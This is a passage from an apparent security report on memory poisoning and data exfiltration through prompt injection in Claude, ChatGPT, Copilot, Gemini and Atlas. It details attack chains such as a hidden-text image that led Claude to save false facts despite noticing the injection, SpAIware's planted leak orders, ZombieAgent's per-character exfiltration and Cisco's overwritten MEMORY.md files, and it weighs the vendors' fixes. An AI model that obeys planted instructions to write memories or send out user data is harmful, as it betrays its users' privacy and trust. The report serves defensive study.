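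Pausing memory is useful after an incident because it stops a planted entry from affecting answers without destroying the evidence. Claude also doesn't later save material from chats held during the pause. But Anthropic says users can delete individual memories while memory is on, so a user may have to resume memory to delete the planted entry, ideally before starting another chat.

### Notices for sensitive topics, and apparently for little else

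By default, Claude doesn't save information about sensitive subjects, including health, ethnicity, religious beliefs, politics and gender identity. This should keep out a planted claim that the user has diabetes, for example, if Claude recognises the subject as sensitive. It doesn't cover planted claims about the user's job title or preferred suppliers. Anthropic introduced the rule for privacy and has published no tests of it against planted text.

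Users can opt in to saving sensitive topics. Claude then shows a notice above the message box each time it saves one, and the user can review the entry. If the user's mobile app is too old to show the notice, Claude doesn't save the topic. This is an unusually good rule because it prevents Claude from saving a sensitive topic without showing the user a notice.

Anthropic describes no such notice for ordinary topics. Its help page says that searches of past chats appear as tool calls with citations to the original conversations, but it describes no link from a saved topic to the chat behind it. The interface may still show ordinary saves in some way that the page leaves out. A tester could check by mentioning a new hobby in a chat and watching the screen.

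The sensitive-topic rule shows that Anthropic can make a save depend on whether the user will see it. Applying the rule to every topic would notify users of saves better than ChatGPT's "Memory updated" line does, especially if the notice named the document Claude had been reading. Users would also see many more notices, which may be why Anthropic hasn't done this.

### An image that planted four false facts

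Embrace The Red's *Breaking Opus 4.7 with ChatGPT (Hacking Claude's Memory)* describes the best-documented attack on the chat product's memory. Rehberger asked ChatGPT to create an image containing a puzzle whose solution was a fact about the user. The image also contained a hint, in dark text on a black background, that pointed Claude towards its memory tool. He gave the image to Claude Opus 4.7 and asked only for an analysis.

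Claude worked through the puzzle, looked up its existing memories and added four new ones. According to these, the user was called Neo, was 43, worked as an astronaut at NASA, and liked ice cream and cookies. Claude then used these false facts in later conversations.

This happened in 5 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 80%. Rehberger used a new account with no memories or chat history because his own was full of security research that might have influenced Claude. The rate could be higher or lower on an ordinary user's account.

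In every attempt, Claude noticed a possible injection or questioned whether it should save the information, but in half of them it saved it anyway. A write block would have prevented the save regardless of Claude's decision, because the chat contained an uploaded image.

Rehberger did find Opus 4.6 and later models much harder to attack than their predecessors. Most well-known attacks no longer worked, and he had more trouble triggering the memory tool than external tools connected to Claude. He suggests that Anthropic can train the model more thoroughly on tools that Anthropic knows about in advance. He also found that versions of the model that reason before answering were more susceptible than those that don't, which is why he used a puzzle.

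#### A rule against saving commands

Claude's instructions for the tool included the rule "Never store verbatim commands", which may have limited the damage. Rehberger found standing instructions harder to plant than facts. The rule is aimed at ongoing data theft and does less to prevent false answers, because a planted memory such as "the user prefers this supplier" is worded as a fact rather than a command.

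He wondered whether Anthropic had added the rule in response to earlier research on ChatGPT and Windsurf, an AI programming tool, but had no confirmation. If so, it would be the only control in the chat product added in response to a disclosure of memory poisoning. The rule is only guidance, and the model could fail to follow it, just as it went ahead despite its suspicions about the image. The same instructions told Claude to check with the user before removing or replacing a memory, but not before adding one.

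#### How Anthropic handled the report

Rehberger reported the problem in March 2026 through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws. Anthropic closed the ticket as a safety issue. He then sent the research to its model bug bounty, as he had been encouraged to do, and got no reply.

Opus 4.7 came out on 16 April, so the report must have been about an earlier model. Rehberger says he retested a demonstration he had built for Opus 4.6. The weakness therefore seems to have still been present in a model released after Anthropic received the report.

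OpenAI had also closed a report of planted memories as a safety matter, and Google had rated one as an abuse risk. Of the four vendors, only Microsoft told Rehberger that it had fixed the false write in its chat assistant. Anthropic does fix ordinary data leaks. Willison (2024) reported in December that it had fixed an image-loading leak in Claude's iOS app.

Rehberger tested the older memory design, which used a separate tool for edits. Claude has saved topics differently since July 2026, so his result doesn't establish whether the same image would work now. No one has reported a fix.

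### Few other disclosures about the chat product

Another disclosed attack read from Claude's memory but did not write to it. *Claudy Day* (Luz, 2026) described how a link that prefilled Claude's text box could include instructions the user couldn't see. When the user pressed Enter, Claude followed them along with the visible prompt. The hidden instructions could tell Claude to search past chats and memory for sensitive information, save the results in a file and upload it to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude's code sandbox blocked most outside connections but allowed this one because the address belonged to Anthropic.

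Anthropic fixed the hidden-instructions flaw. As of 27 May 2026 it was still working on the other two, the upload route and a redirect that could disguise the link as a trusted Anthropic address. Luz didn't report planting a memory, but the same link could presumably have been used to attempt it, since its instructions arrived as part of the user's own message. Microsoft (2026) includes Claude among the assistants that accept prefilled prompts in links, but that alone doesn't show that a promotional link has written to Claude's memory.

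This is little evidence for a product with memory on by default. It includes one successful attack on a design that most users no longer have, but no published test of the current design. It is therefore unknown whether untrusted content can write to Claude's memory today.

### Memory files in Claude Code

Claude Code has a separate memory system. Its notes are text files called MEMORY.md on the user's computer, and in August 2026 they weren't shared with chat or Cowork, according to a statement Anthropic gave The Register, cited by TechRepublic. The change in version 2.1.50 is the clearest case of Anthropic altering memory in response to a poisoning disclosure.

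The attack that prompted it, which Cisco found, differs from the others in this comparison because the model didn't write the false note.

1. A developer asks Claude Code to set up a software project from an untrusted source.
2. Claude offers to install the packages that the project needs, and the developer agrees.
3. One package runs a script during installation, as the package manager allows.
4. The script overwrites the memory files of every project on the computer. It also changes Claude Code's settings so that text chosen by the attacker enters the context before each prompt.
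5. Claude Code loads the first 200 lines of each memory file into its system prompt and treats them as instructions with high authority.

The script also changed the developer's command-line settings to turn automatic memory back on at every launch, even if the developer had disabled it.

Cisco's researchers first planted a harmless instruction to begin every reply with a set phrase, and Claude complied each time. They then planted bad security advice. When they asked where to store a secret key, Claude recommended putting it in the project's shared source code, advised against the usual safe methods and gave no warning.

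Blocking writes from Claude's own tools wouldn't have stopped this attack, because ordinary code changed the files. Claude Code would have needed to check who had changed them or give their contents less authority. Anthropic chose the second approach, removing user memories from the system prompt. Cisco says this significantly reduces the problem it found. Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026) calls the method "remediated", which is stronger than Cisco's description. The evidence for the fix is grade two, and Cisco doesn't report repeating the attack on the new version or any change to the settings that insert text before each prompt.

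Anthropic told Cisco that it fully trusts the computer's user and any script running on that user's behalf, and that users are responsible for checking the software they install. There is a good argument for this position, since a hostile script with the user's permissions could already steal the secret key, and protecting one text file from it would achieve little. But while people know to look for malware after a bad installation, few would think to check their programming assistant's notes, so the planted advice could keep weakening new code after they had removed the package.

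### The developer memory tool

Other companies can add memory to products they build on Claude. As of November 2026, Anthropic's *Memory tool* explains that the model only requests changes to a set of files. The developer's application accepts or rejects each request and stores the results wherever the developer chooses. Claude can issue six commands, and it could use any of them to follow an injected instruction as well as a legitimate one.

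| Command | Normal use | Use in an attack |
|---|---|---|
| view | List or read files | Bring a planted note back into the context |
| create | Make a new file | Add a false note |
| str_replace | Replace text within a file | Change one detail in an accurate note |
| insert | Add text at a chosen line | Put a false claim inside a trusted file |
| delete | Remove a file or folder | Erase real memories or signs of the attack |
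| rename | Rename or move a file | Put a false note where the application expects a trusted one |

Anthropic automatically instructs Claude to check its memory folder before doing anything else and to record its progress as it works. This makes the memory tool useful for long tasks, but it also means Claude will look for notes at the start of every session, including any that an outsider planted in an earlier one.

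The documentation makes four safeguards the developer's responsibility:

- removing sensitive data, since Claude usually refuses to save it but may not always do so;
- limiting the size of files;
- deleting files that nobody has used for a long time;
- checking that every file path stays inside the memory folder.

The last check matters because a path can contain symbols that lead to a parent folder. Without it, an injected instruction could get the application to read or change files unrelated to memory. None of the four checks tests whether a note is true or who supplied it, so a false preference in a small, recent file in the right folder would pass them all.

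The developer is still well placed to add a real write block. The application can detect when it has given Claude a web page or email, and from then on it can refuse create, insert and the other commands that change memory, or ask the user first. If a product built on Claude saves a poisoned file, the buyer should ask the product's developer what controls it applies, because Anthropic neither stores the file nor carries out the write.

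Anthropic shares responsibility where it supplies the code. It offers developers a ready-made component that stores the files on a local disk, and the TypeScript version contained a faulty path check. NIST's *CVE-2026-34451 Detail* lists the affected versions as 0.79.0 up to, but not including, 0.81.0. The check only compared the beginning of the path, so permission for a folder named "memory" would also cover a neighbouring "memory-old" folder. GitLab confirms that an injected instruction could use this to read and write files there. OSV's *CVE-2026-34451* (2026) rates the flaw 6.3 (medium) and gives its publication date as 31 March 2026.

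A related flaw affected one of the two Python versions. According to GitLab, the component checked a path but then used an unchecked form of it, which gave a local attacker time to redirect it. Anthropic fixed this in version 0.87.0. Even developers who followed the documentation and used Anthropic's own component could have had either flaw, so a buyer should ask which version a product uses.

### Read-only memory for hosted agents

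Anthropic also hosts memory for Managed Agents, a service that runs developers' agents on its platform. The June 2026 version of Anthropic's *Using agent memory* warns developers that a successful prompt injection could write malicious content to a memory store, and that later sessions would read it as trusted memory. It advises read-only access for any store that the agent doesn't need to change. Anthropic's consumer help page has no such direct warning.

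The file system enforces this setting, so a read-only store rejects any write the model attempts. This is a stage 3 control in code, but a coarse one. The developer sets it when a session begins and can't add or remove stores during the session, so an agent that has to learn something needs a writable store from the start. Read-write access is the default, which leaves developers who skip the warning exposed.

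For memory stores that agents can change, Anthropic keeps a version of every edit and records which session made it. As of November 2026, it kept versions for 30 days, and kept recent versions of existing memories for longer. A developer can find a suspicious change and write the earlier text back, even if the agent has deleted the memory. The record doesn't show which web page led to the edit, but the developer can look for the page in the session's log of tool calls. MITRE and OWASP recommend a similar combination of history and rollback. Anthropic's help page describes neither for someone who finds a false topic in an ordinary Claude account.

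## Closing data leaks instead of blocking the false memory

Most documented fixes for assistants with memory stop data from leaking, while far fewer stop an outsider from planting a false memory. The clearest example is SpAIware, an attack on ChatGPT that Johann Rehberger made public in September 2024. It needed both a planted memory and a data leak, and OpenAI fixed only the leak.

### SpAIware: from one web page to every later chat

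In April 2023, before ChatGPT had memory, Rehberger reported that planted instructions could make it leak data through image addresses. The theft ended with the conversation. Memory removed that limit, as Embrace The Red shows in a demonstration on ChatGPT's macOS app:

1. The user opens a hostile web page or document in ChatGPT.
2. Instructions in it get ChatGPT to save a memory, which is a standing order to add an image to each reply and put the user's data in its address.
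3. The user starts a new conversation, and the note enters the context along with the real memories.
4. ChatGPT follows the note. The app requests the image, and the outsider's server receives what the user typed and what ChatGPT answered.
5. The same thing happens with every later message, in that chat and in new ones.

Rehberger later extended the attack so that the attacker could also send instructions to ChatGPT. His paper *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a planted memory that makes ChatGPT keep checking a central server for new instructions, an arrangement security specialists call command and control. The attacker then doesn't have to decide in advance what to steal.

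OpenAI fixed the leak in version 1.2024.247 of the macOS app, about three months after Rehberger sent it the full demonstration. Because outsiders could still plant notes, he advised users to check their lists for suspicious entries. Users who installed the update but never checked would presumably have kept any planted notes.

### Why each new app reopened the leak

OpenAI already had a defence against data leaks through images when it released the macOS app. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* describes how it worked in December 2023. Before displaying an image, ChatGPT's web app sent the image's address to an OpenAI service called url_safe. If the service flagged the address as unsafe, the app didn't load the image.

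The protection depended on each app requesting the check. OpenAI's servers sent the reply with the dangerous address still in it, and any app that skipped the check, as the iOS app did, would load the image. Rehberger warned at the time that OpenAI would have to add the check to each app separately, and in 2024 both the macOS and Android apps came out without it. He had suggested checking addresses on the server instead, which would have protected every app, including future ones. He guessed that OpenAI put the check in the app so that replies could appear on screen as the model produced them.

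Even when an app did check addresses with url_safe, some data got through. Rehberger tried 36 image addresses on his own server, one for each letter and digit, and nine passed. He couldn't work out why the address for "a" passed and the one for "d" did not. Schwartzman (2024), in *Exfiltration of personal information from ChatGPT via prompt injection*, also got personal data out of ChatGPT, and warned that memory made the problem worse because an attacker could have ChatGPT watch for particular details over time.

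A larger gap came from trusting whole domains. Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection* explains that url_safe accepted addresses on windows.net, where Microsoft rents storage to the public. Rehberger opened an account there, got ChatGPT to load an image from it, and read the stolen text in the account's logs. The text came from the user's recent conversations, and he says the same method could take saved memories.

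He had reported this bypass in October 2024, a month after the SpAIware fix. Around August 2025, OpenAI added defences that stopped it, so for about ten months an outsider could have planted a new note that used windows.net instead of a private server. Nobody has reported such an attack.

### Loading only addresses that are already public

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (January 2026) describes a stricter rule and explains why the company doesn't rely on a list of trusted sites. Many reputable sites forward visitors to other addresses, so a request can start at a trusted domain and end at an attacker's server. A short list would also produce so many warnings that users would learn to click through them.

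ChatGPT checks a link's exact address against an index built by OpenAI's crawler, a program that records addresses it finds on the public web and has no access to conversations or accounts. If the address is in the index, ChatGPT can load it automatically. If it isn't, ChatGPT either looks for another source or warns the user that the link may contain information from the conversation. A news article therefore loads normally, but the same address with the user's birthday added to the end should not, because the crawler would not have found it.

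In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, Rehberger welcomed the design but doubted that every team at OpenAI would know to use it, a reasonable worry given what happened with url_safe. As he understands it, ChatGPT treats any address the user types into a chat as safe for the rest of that chat.

Google says that Gemini doesn't display any images from external addresses and that Safe Browsing, Google's service for identifying dangerous sites, detects suspicious links. According to Embrace The Red, Google also uses its search index to decide which addresses Gemini may open by itself, much as OpenAI uses its crawler.

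Blocking images stops only the leaks that use images. Gemini's block didn't cover its browsing tool, which Tenable used to leak saved information. Gemini put the user's details into a web address and opened it without asking for confirmation. The flaw has since been fixed.

Outside tests of ChatGPT's newer defences give mixed results. *An Empirical Study of Privacy Leakage Chains via Prompt Injection* (2026) includes a log from 3 February 2026, six days after OpenAI's post, in which ChatGPT requested a web address containing an invented person's birthday and the receiving server recorded it. That address is very unlikely to have been in a public index. Perhaps the check didn't yet cover that route, or an exception applied, such as the one for addresses the user has typed. The study presents this as a proof of concept and gives no success rate.

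*The Framing Gap* (2026), published in August, is more favourable. Its attacks made a model leak a secret in up to 100% of trials through the developer API, but in none of 48 valid trials in the ChatGPT product. That result is consistent with a true leak rate of up to about 6%, and the researchers couldn't tell which part of the product had stopped the attacks. The paper is still the best independent evidence that stealing data from ChatGPT had become harder by mid-2026. It did not test whether a web page could still write a memory.

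OpenAI's rule is meant to stop ChatGPT from quietly sending private data in a URL. The company says it does not guarantee that a page is trustworthy or free of harmful instructions. A planted note could in principle still be used for command and control by sending ChatGPT to a fixed public page to collect new instructions, because such a page can be in the index and a request for it contains no private data.

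### How much a choice of addresses can reveal

Even if every permitted address is public, the assistant still chooses which one to load, and whoever runs the server sees the choice. Suppose an outsider controls N addresses that pass the check. One request can then convey at most

$$\log_2 N$$

bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. A series of k requests can convey at most k times as much. An attacker reaches the limit by giving each address a different meaning and having the assistant load the one that matches the data.

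With 36 pages, one for each letter and digit, each request conveys one character, or about 5.2 bits. A site of any size probably has 36 pages in the index already. Rehberger described this trick of sending one character per request in 2023, and he says in his post on OpenAI's paper that it still applies and OpenAI acknowledges it. ZombieAgent, a later attack on ChatGPT's connected apps, also used one prepared address per character, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Reveal Reprompt Attack Allowing Single-Click Data Exfiltration From Microsoft Copilot* (2026).

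The table shows the minimum number of requests needed to leak two kinds of secret. It assumes the message uses only 36 different characters and the assistant encodes everything perfectly, which a real model might not do.

| Permitted addresses (N) | Bits per request | Requests for a six-digit login code | Requests for a 2,000-character email |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3.2 | 7 | 3,262 |
| 36 | 5.2 | 4 | 2,000 |
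| 4,096 | 12 | 2 | 862 |

The first row uses the nine addresses that passed url_safe in Rehberger's 2023 test. Blocking the other 27 slowed the leak but didn't stop it, because two requests to nine addresses have 81 possible combinations, enough to represent every letter and digit. The defence protects long documents much better than short secrets. Copying an email would take hundreds of requests, which a vendor could notice or limit, while a login code needs only a handful.

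*Silent Egress* (2026) tested agents that automatically preview web addresses and found that splitting a secret across several requests could evade checks that look at each request separately. But splitting also made the attack less reliable, reducing the paper's Leak@1 score by 73%.

Rehberger suggests caching each page for a few minutes, or refusing to visit the same address twice in a session. Either would make it harder to send repeated characters. If an attacker could use each of 36 addresses only once, and the requests arrived in no reliable order, the attacker would learn only which addresses had received a request. That is at most 36 bits per session, or about seven characters, which is still enough for a login code. A planted memory would weaken such a limit, because the attacker could use the same instruction to send a few more characters in every new conversation.

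A vendor can go further by removing the assistant's choice of which links to follow. Willison (2026) describes an attack on Claude that revealed the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic said it had already found the problem internally, and fixed it by preventing Claude's web-fetching tool from following links in pages it had fetched. This limited Claude's browsing, but it also stopped hostile pages from extracting information about the user through the links Claude chose to follow.

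### Copilot's reliance on content security policy

Microsoft instead used a content security policy to fix an image leak in Bing Chat, Copilot's predecessor, in May 2023. With this policy, a website sends the browser a list of outside addresses from which a page may load images, fonts and other resources. The browser blocks the rest. Anyone can inspect the list, whereas outsiders had to guess how url_safe worked.

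However, the policy is only as strict as the list, and Microsoft 365 Copilot appears inside many programs with different lists. Rehberger found that some of these lists were very permissive. They included a Microsoft domain on which customers can control their own addresses, test systems, and what looked like addresses added by individual employees. He concluded that the policy was not a reliable security boundary for Copilot.

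Superhuman's email software failed in a similar way. Willison (2026) reports that its policy allowed images from a Google domain that also hosts Google Forms. A hostile email could make the assistant submit the contents of dozens of other emails to an attacker's form, and the browser treated each submission as an image from a trusted site.

#### The HTML preview leak

In autumn 2025 Rehberger noticed that Microsoft 365 Copilot could display a small web page inside the chat. The preview removed ordinary images, but a page could also load external fonts, and the policy on fonts was even looser than the one on images. Copilot showed the page's code by default, so at first the user had to switch to the preview before anything leaked. Rehberger got round this by planting instructions that included a request to open the preview.

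In his demonstration, someone opens a shared Word document and greets Copilot. The document's hidden instructions make Copilot find an email, put its contents into the address of a font and open the preview. When the program requests the font, it sends the email's contents to the attacker's server. The attack worked in Word on the desktop, Word online and Excel.

Rehberger combined this leak with a planted memory to create SpAIware for Copilot. The note about passwords and codes from his Einstein document kept the leak going in later chats. He sent Microsoft the combined attack on 19 November 2025, about a month after reporting the leak. On 6 December, Microsoft said it had fixed the memory write, but the leak stayed open until 5 March 2026, 140 days after the first report.

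Microsoft therefore fixed the two parts in the opposite order from OpenAI. For the 89 days between the two fixes, an attacker could still use a document to steal data during a chat. Any note planted before 6 December could presumably also have kept leaking secrets.

### Three more ways out of Copilot

Researchers went on to disclose further Copilot leaks during 2026:

- **Reprompt** affected consumer Copilot. A link started a prompt in the victim's session, and Copilot's safeguard against leaks checked only the first web request, so the attacker could get past it by having Copilot do everything twice, as Taler (2026), in *Reprompt*, explains.
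- **SearchLeak** affected Microsoft 365 Copilot's enterprise search. Taler (2026), in *SearchLeak*, describes how the browser loaded an image before Copilot had finished making the reply safe. The image's address pointed to Bing, which the content security policy allowed, and Bing's own servers then passed the stolen text to the attacker.
- **ReLeak** is the name Cato AI Labs gave to three attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot that began with a hostile email. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* lists the routes in the report of 3 December 2026 as image addresses fetched by Bing, links in documents that Copilot generated, and code run in a sandbox that was supposed to have no outside connection.

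Microsoft patched all of them. The Reprompt fix took about four and a half months, from 31 August 2025 to 13 January 2026, according to Harper's *This Copilot Exploit Bypasses Safeguards, Steals Data, Even After Chat Is Closed*. The ReLeak fixes were quicker. Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* says Cato reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August 2026 and Microsoft issued the patches between 17 September and 15 November.

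A content security policy controls only what the user's browser loads, which leaves other routes for data to leak. In SearchLeak, the browser contacted only Bing, which the policy allowed, but the policy didn't control where Bing sent requests next. The document route in ReLeak didn't need the browser at all, because Microsoft's background systems opened the links, sometimes after the chat had ended. ReLeak also sent data out through Bing, although Microsoft had already patched SearchLeak by then. Cato's researchers, some of whom had found a comparable Copilot flaw called EchoLeak in 2025, said that "too little progress has been made".

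Reprompt and Rehberger's consumer memory flaw were both open from his report in October 2025 until Microsoft's fix on 6 December. During those weeks, attackers had a way to plant notes in consumer Copilot's memory and a way to send data out. No one is known to have combined them, and a planted note might not have triggered the leak as reliably as a link did. But different researchers reported the two flaws, and someone assessing either one separately would have underestimated the danger.

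### Should vendors fix leaks first?

The two repairs prevent different harms, as the table shows.

| | Data can get out | Data can't get out |
|---|---|---|
| **An outsider can plant notes** | Continuing theft and false answers, as in ChatGPT's macOS app before September 2024 | False answers, as in the same app just after the fix |
| **An outsider can't plant new notes** | Theft during one chat, and continuing theft through older notes, as in Microsoft 365 Copilot from December 2025 to March 2026 if the memory fix held | False answers from older notes only |

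Rehberger argues for closing data leaks first in his account of the Copilot attacks. He uses Willison's term "lethal trifecta" for an assistant that has private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside. Microsoft 365 Copilot has the first two by design, since people use it to read their email and shared files. No known method reliably stops a language model from following planted instructions. Rehberger therefore calls outside communication the "only part of this system that is realistically enforceable".

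There are other good reasons to close leaks first. A closed leak protects people who already have a planted note, even if neither they nor the vendor can find it. The September 2024 update did this for any SpAIware note that used the image route. The same repair prevents thefts that never involve memory. A suspicious network request is also easier to detect than a suspicious saved preference. In its tests, *Silent Egress* found that checks on the assistant's visible replies missed 95% of successful leaks, while network traffic revealed leaks without false alarms in the control runs.

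The main objection to closing data leaks instead of blocking false memories is that a false memory can distort the assistant's answers without leaking any data. Even if OpenAI's index of public addresses worked perfectly, it would not stop a planted preference for one supplier, or a note that makes the assistant play down a security warning, as in Varonis's CoSnitch research.

Old notes may also become dangerous again. A SpAIware note that names an image server would start leaking data if OpenAI released another app without the image check, as it did with its macOS and Android apps. The note wouldn't automatically work with an unrelated flaw, such as the font leak in Copilot, unless the attacker had worded it very broadly or it could collect new instructions. Dormant notes are therefore less of a threat than the number of later leaks suggests, but vendors have reopened the same kind of leak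 often enough that leaving the notes in place is risky.

Rehberger also compares only the three parts of the trifecta, and saving a memory isn't one of them. Software can refuse a call to the memory tool just as it can refuse to load an address, and he recommends limiting what an assistant can do as well as where it can send data. His reasoning supports closing an open leak urgently, but it doesn't justify letting instructions in a stranger's document use the memory tool afterwards.

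## Switching memory off in agent, browsing and connected-app modes

A vendor can switch memory off for an entire type of session instead of judging each write. An assistant that opens strangers' web pages or works in the user's mailbox then can't add to memory, and may not be able to read it either. OpenAI did this when it launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025. Since then, OpenAI and its competitors have mostly connected memory to more modes.

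### Blocking writes and blocking reads

Switching memory off can mean blocking writes, so that the session leaves no new notes, or blocking reads, so that stored notes and past chats stay out of the context. Suppose an assistant looking for a hotel opens a hostile page. If only writes are blocked, the page can't plant a note, but it can still try to get the assistant to send out the user's real memories. According to Embrace The Red, Rehberger got the idea for stealing ChatGPT's chat history when he saw that all of it was in the system prompt, where an injection could access it. If only reads are blocked, the context contains no memories to steal and a note planted last month can't influence the booking, but the page could still plant a new one for a later chat.

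| Attack | Writes blocked | Reads blocked | Both blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| A page plants a new note | Stopped | Possible | Stopped |
| A page makes the assistant leak stored memories | Possible | Stopped | Stopped |
| An old planted note influences the session | Possible | Stopped | Stopped |
| A page falsifies the current answer or steals from a connected mailbox | Possible | Possible | Possible |

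The table assumes that software enforces the block for the whole session. Gemini's block, which lasted one turn, shows what happens otherwise.

### ChatGPT agent launched without memory

ChatGPT agent could operate a remote web browser, run code and use connectors in a single task. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) lists disabling memory among the defences against prompt injection, on the grounds that injections might try to steal data from memory. Disabling memory would also have stopped injections from planting notes there, but OpenAI doesn't mention that risk. The stated reason supports blocking reads from memory, but it gives OpenAI no particular reason to keep writes off if the company later decides that data theft is under control.

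The system card's test results show why data theft was a concern. When attacks came through the visual browser, the model resisted 95% of irrelevant instructions. It resisted only 78% of attempts to steal data already in the conversation, which would include any memories loaded into the context, and 67% of attempts that required it to fetch the data first. The o3 version of Operator, OpenAI's earlier agent, did better on both theft tests, resisting 80% and 75% of attempts. These figures cover the model alone, without the filters and confirmations around it.

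VentureBeat links the decision to attacks in which testers leaked data a little at a time. OpenAI withheld the details of specific attacks from the system card, so readers can't confirm this from the card.

OpenAI said it might revisit the decision, but its help page for the agent, *ChatGPT agent*, doesn't mention memory being restored. By 5 September 2026, the page said that the agent was no longer available and directed users to ChatGPT Work, which OpenAI had introduced on 9 July as an agent for longer tasks across connected apps and files. Work can also use a browser on OpenAI's servers. One example in *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* is tracking a package with details from connected email. A single task can therefore draw on both emails and web pages written by strangers.

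OpenAI's launch decision about memory in ChatGPT agent doesn't show how memory works in its replacement, Work. A buyer could save an unusual seating preference, ask Work to find a flight, and see whether the preference affects the result. Checking memory for new entries afterwards would test whether Work also writes to it.

### ZombieAgent and the order of use

In autumn 2025 OpenAI also kept memory and connectors partly separate in ordinary chats. The evidence comes from Radware's *ZombieAgent*, in which the security company describes two barriers:

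- once ChatGPT had used a connector, it couldn't use memory in the same chat;
- ChatGPT wouldn't open an attacker's web address if the address came from memory.

The first barrier comes closest to a write block of anything the researchers discussed here have reported for ChatGPT. It should have stopped an email opened through a connector from adding a note directly, and perhaps also the connected Google Doc that Rehberger used in 2024. The second would have hindered notes containing an outside server's address, as in SpAIware. Radware doesn't say when OpenAI introduced either barrier.

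However, ChatGPT could still use memory first and a connector afterwards. Uploaded files could also make it create, change or delete memories. Zvika Babo, Radware's researcher, combined these gaps:

1. The attacker emails the victim instructions and a list of prepared web addresses, and separately shares a file.
2. The user gives the file to ChatGPT. Its instructions save a rule telling ChatGPT to consult the attacker's email whenever the user sends a message.
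3. In a new chat, ChatGPT gets the rule from memory and opens the mailbox through the connector.
4. It reads the email and follows the instructions there, sending out data by requesting one prepared address per character.
5. ChatGPT then answers the user's question.

Neither barrier stopped this, because ChatGPT used memory before the connector and the web addresses came from the email. The planted rule only had to point to the email. An attacker could presumably change what ChatGPT did by sending a new email with the same subject line.

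The file also planted a rule to save any sensitive information the user shared. Opening the email should have made memory unavailable for the rest of the chat, and Radware doesn't explain how this rule worked alongside the first.

The research also shows the limits of separating memory from connectors. An email could make ChatGPT steal data once without using memory. A variant collected addresses from the inbox so that the attacker's server could send them the same email. Radware also altered a stored medical history and got harmful advice from ChatGPT. This attack did not require sending data anywhere.

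OpenAI could have banned using memory and connectors in the same chat, whichever came first. But ChatGPT normally has memory from the start of a chat, so banning connectors after memory would make people choose between memory and email access. Blocking memory writes after a file upload would have restricted users much less and stopped this attack at step 2.

Babo reported the attack on 26 September 2025 through Bugcrowd, which reproduced it within four days. He reported a 100% success rate for an improved version, but Radware doesn't give the number of attempts. OpenAI fixed the vulnerability on 16 December, 81 days after the report, and Radware (2026) announced the findings on 8 January.

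After the fix, ChatGPT would open a link from an email only if the link appeared in a well-known public index or the user had supplied it in the chat, according to the press report *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*. Radware records no change to the order in which ChatGPT could use memory and connectors, or to memory writes from files. This is grade two evidence that OpenAI stopped the data leak, but it is not evidence that OpenAI prevented the rule from being planted.

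### Atlas brought memory into the browser

Three months after launching an agent without memory, OpenAI released Atlas, a web browser with ChatGPT built in. *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (OpenAI, 21 October 2025) presented built-in ChatGPT memory as a selling point: conversations in the browser could draw on past chats and saved details.

Atlas also had an agent mode, but the announcement doesn't make clear whether the agent could access memory. OpenAI says the agent couldn't run code in the browser, download files or install extensions, and that users could run it while logged out of websites. Disabled memory isn't among the safeguards listed, but OpenAI gives these only as examples and refers readers to the system card for ChatGPT agent, a product that had launched without memory. In *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, Willison (2025) complained that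 the announcement mostly left prompt injection to that earlier system card.

#### Memories made from web pages

Atlas also introduced browser memories, a separate store of facts about the user's browsing. According to *ChatGPT Atlas*, OpenAI's help page on data controls, the company's servers summarised the pages a user visited and used the summaries to update these memories. A memory might record that the user was planning a trip to Big Sur. OpenAI deleted the page contents immediately after summarising them and deleted the filtered summaries within seven days.

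OpenAI's browser memories were close to the opposite of a write block, because they were made from web pages, which are mostly other people's writing. OpenAI filtered out bank details, medical records and other sensitive data, but these filters, like Claude's excluded categories, would not catch a false preference. Keeping browser memories off until the user opted in was better protection. Users could also hide a page from ChatGPT, which kept it out of browser memories.

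Browser memories and ChatGPT memories had separate switches, so turning one off left the other on. But OpenAI says browser memories took saved memories into account, so a planted ChatGPT memory could in principle have affected what Atlas remembered from later browsing. None of the researchers discussed here reported testing this.

OpenAI scheduled its Atlas browser to stop working on 9 August 2026, and said in *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* that it was moving the browser's agent features into ChatGPT and Codex, its programming assistant. The November 2026 version of OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas retirement* warns users not to assume that uninstalling Atlas or changing ChatGPT's memory settings deletes their Atlas data. It directs questions and requests about that data to OpenAI's Privacy Portal or support team.

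### LayerX's claim about forged requests

About a week after Atlas launched, the browser security company LayerX claimed that a malicious web page could write to ChatGPT's memory through cross-site request forgery. In this attack, a page makes the visitor's browser send a request to another site where the visitor is logged in. The browser automatically attaches the login details, so the other site treats the request as the visitor's own. LayerX says a forged request could put hidden instructions into ChatGPT's memory, where they would affect later conversations on any device using the account.

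LayerX withheld the technical details, so outsiders can't tell whether the request writes to memory directly or submits a prompt that makes ChatGPT save a note. If it writes directly, switching memory off in chats that read web pages wouldn't stop it, because ChatGPT wouldn't have to read the page. OpenAI would need a standard web defence, such as requiring each request to include a secret value that other sites don't know. If it submits a prompt, blocking the memory tool could still help.

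LayerX says the flaw affected ChatGPT users in any browser, but that Atlas users were in more danger because they were logged in by default and the browser was poor at stopping phishing. Atlas stopped 6 of the 103 malicious pages in LayerX's test. The company concludes that Atlas users were up to 90% more exposed than users of Chrome or Edge, but by its own figures, Atlas let through about 78% more attacks than Chrome and twice as many as Edge. These results measure the chance of reaching a malicious page, not how well ChatGPT protects memory.

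LayerX also says the tainted memory could "execute remote code". In its demonstration, ChatGPT wrote a script that would download code from an outside server, so the user still had to run the script. ChatGPT included a warning, though LayerX says it was easy to miss.

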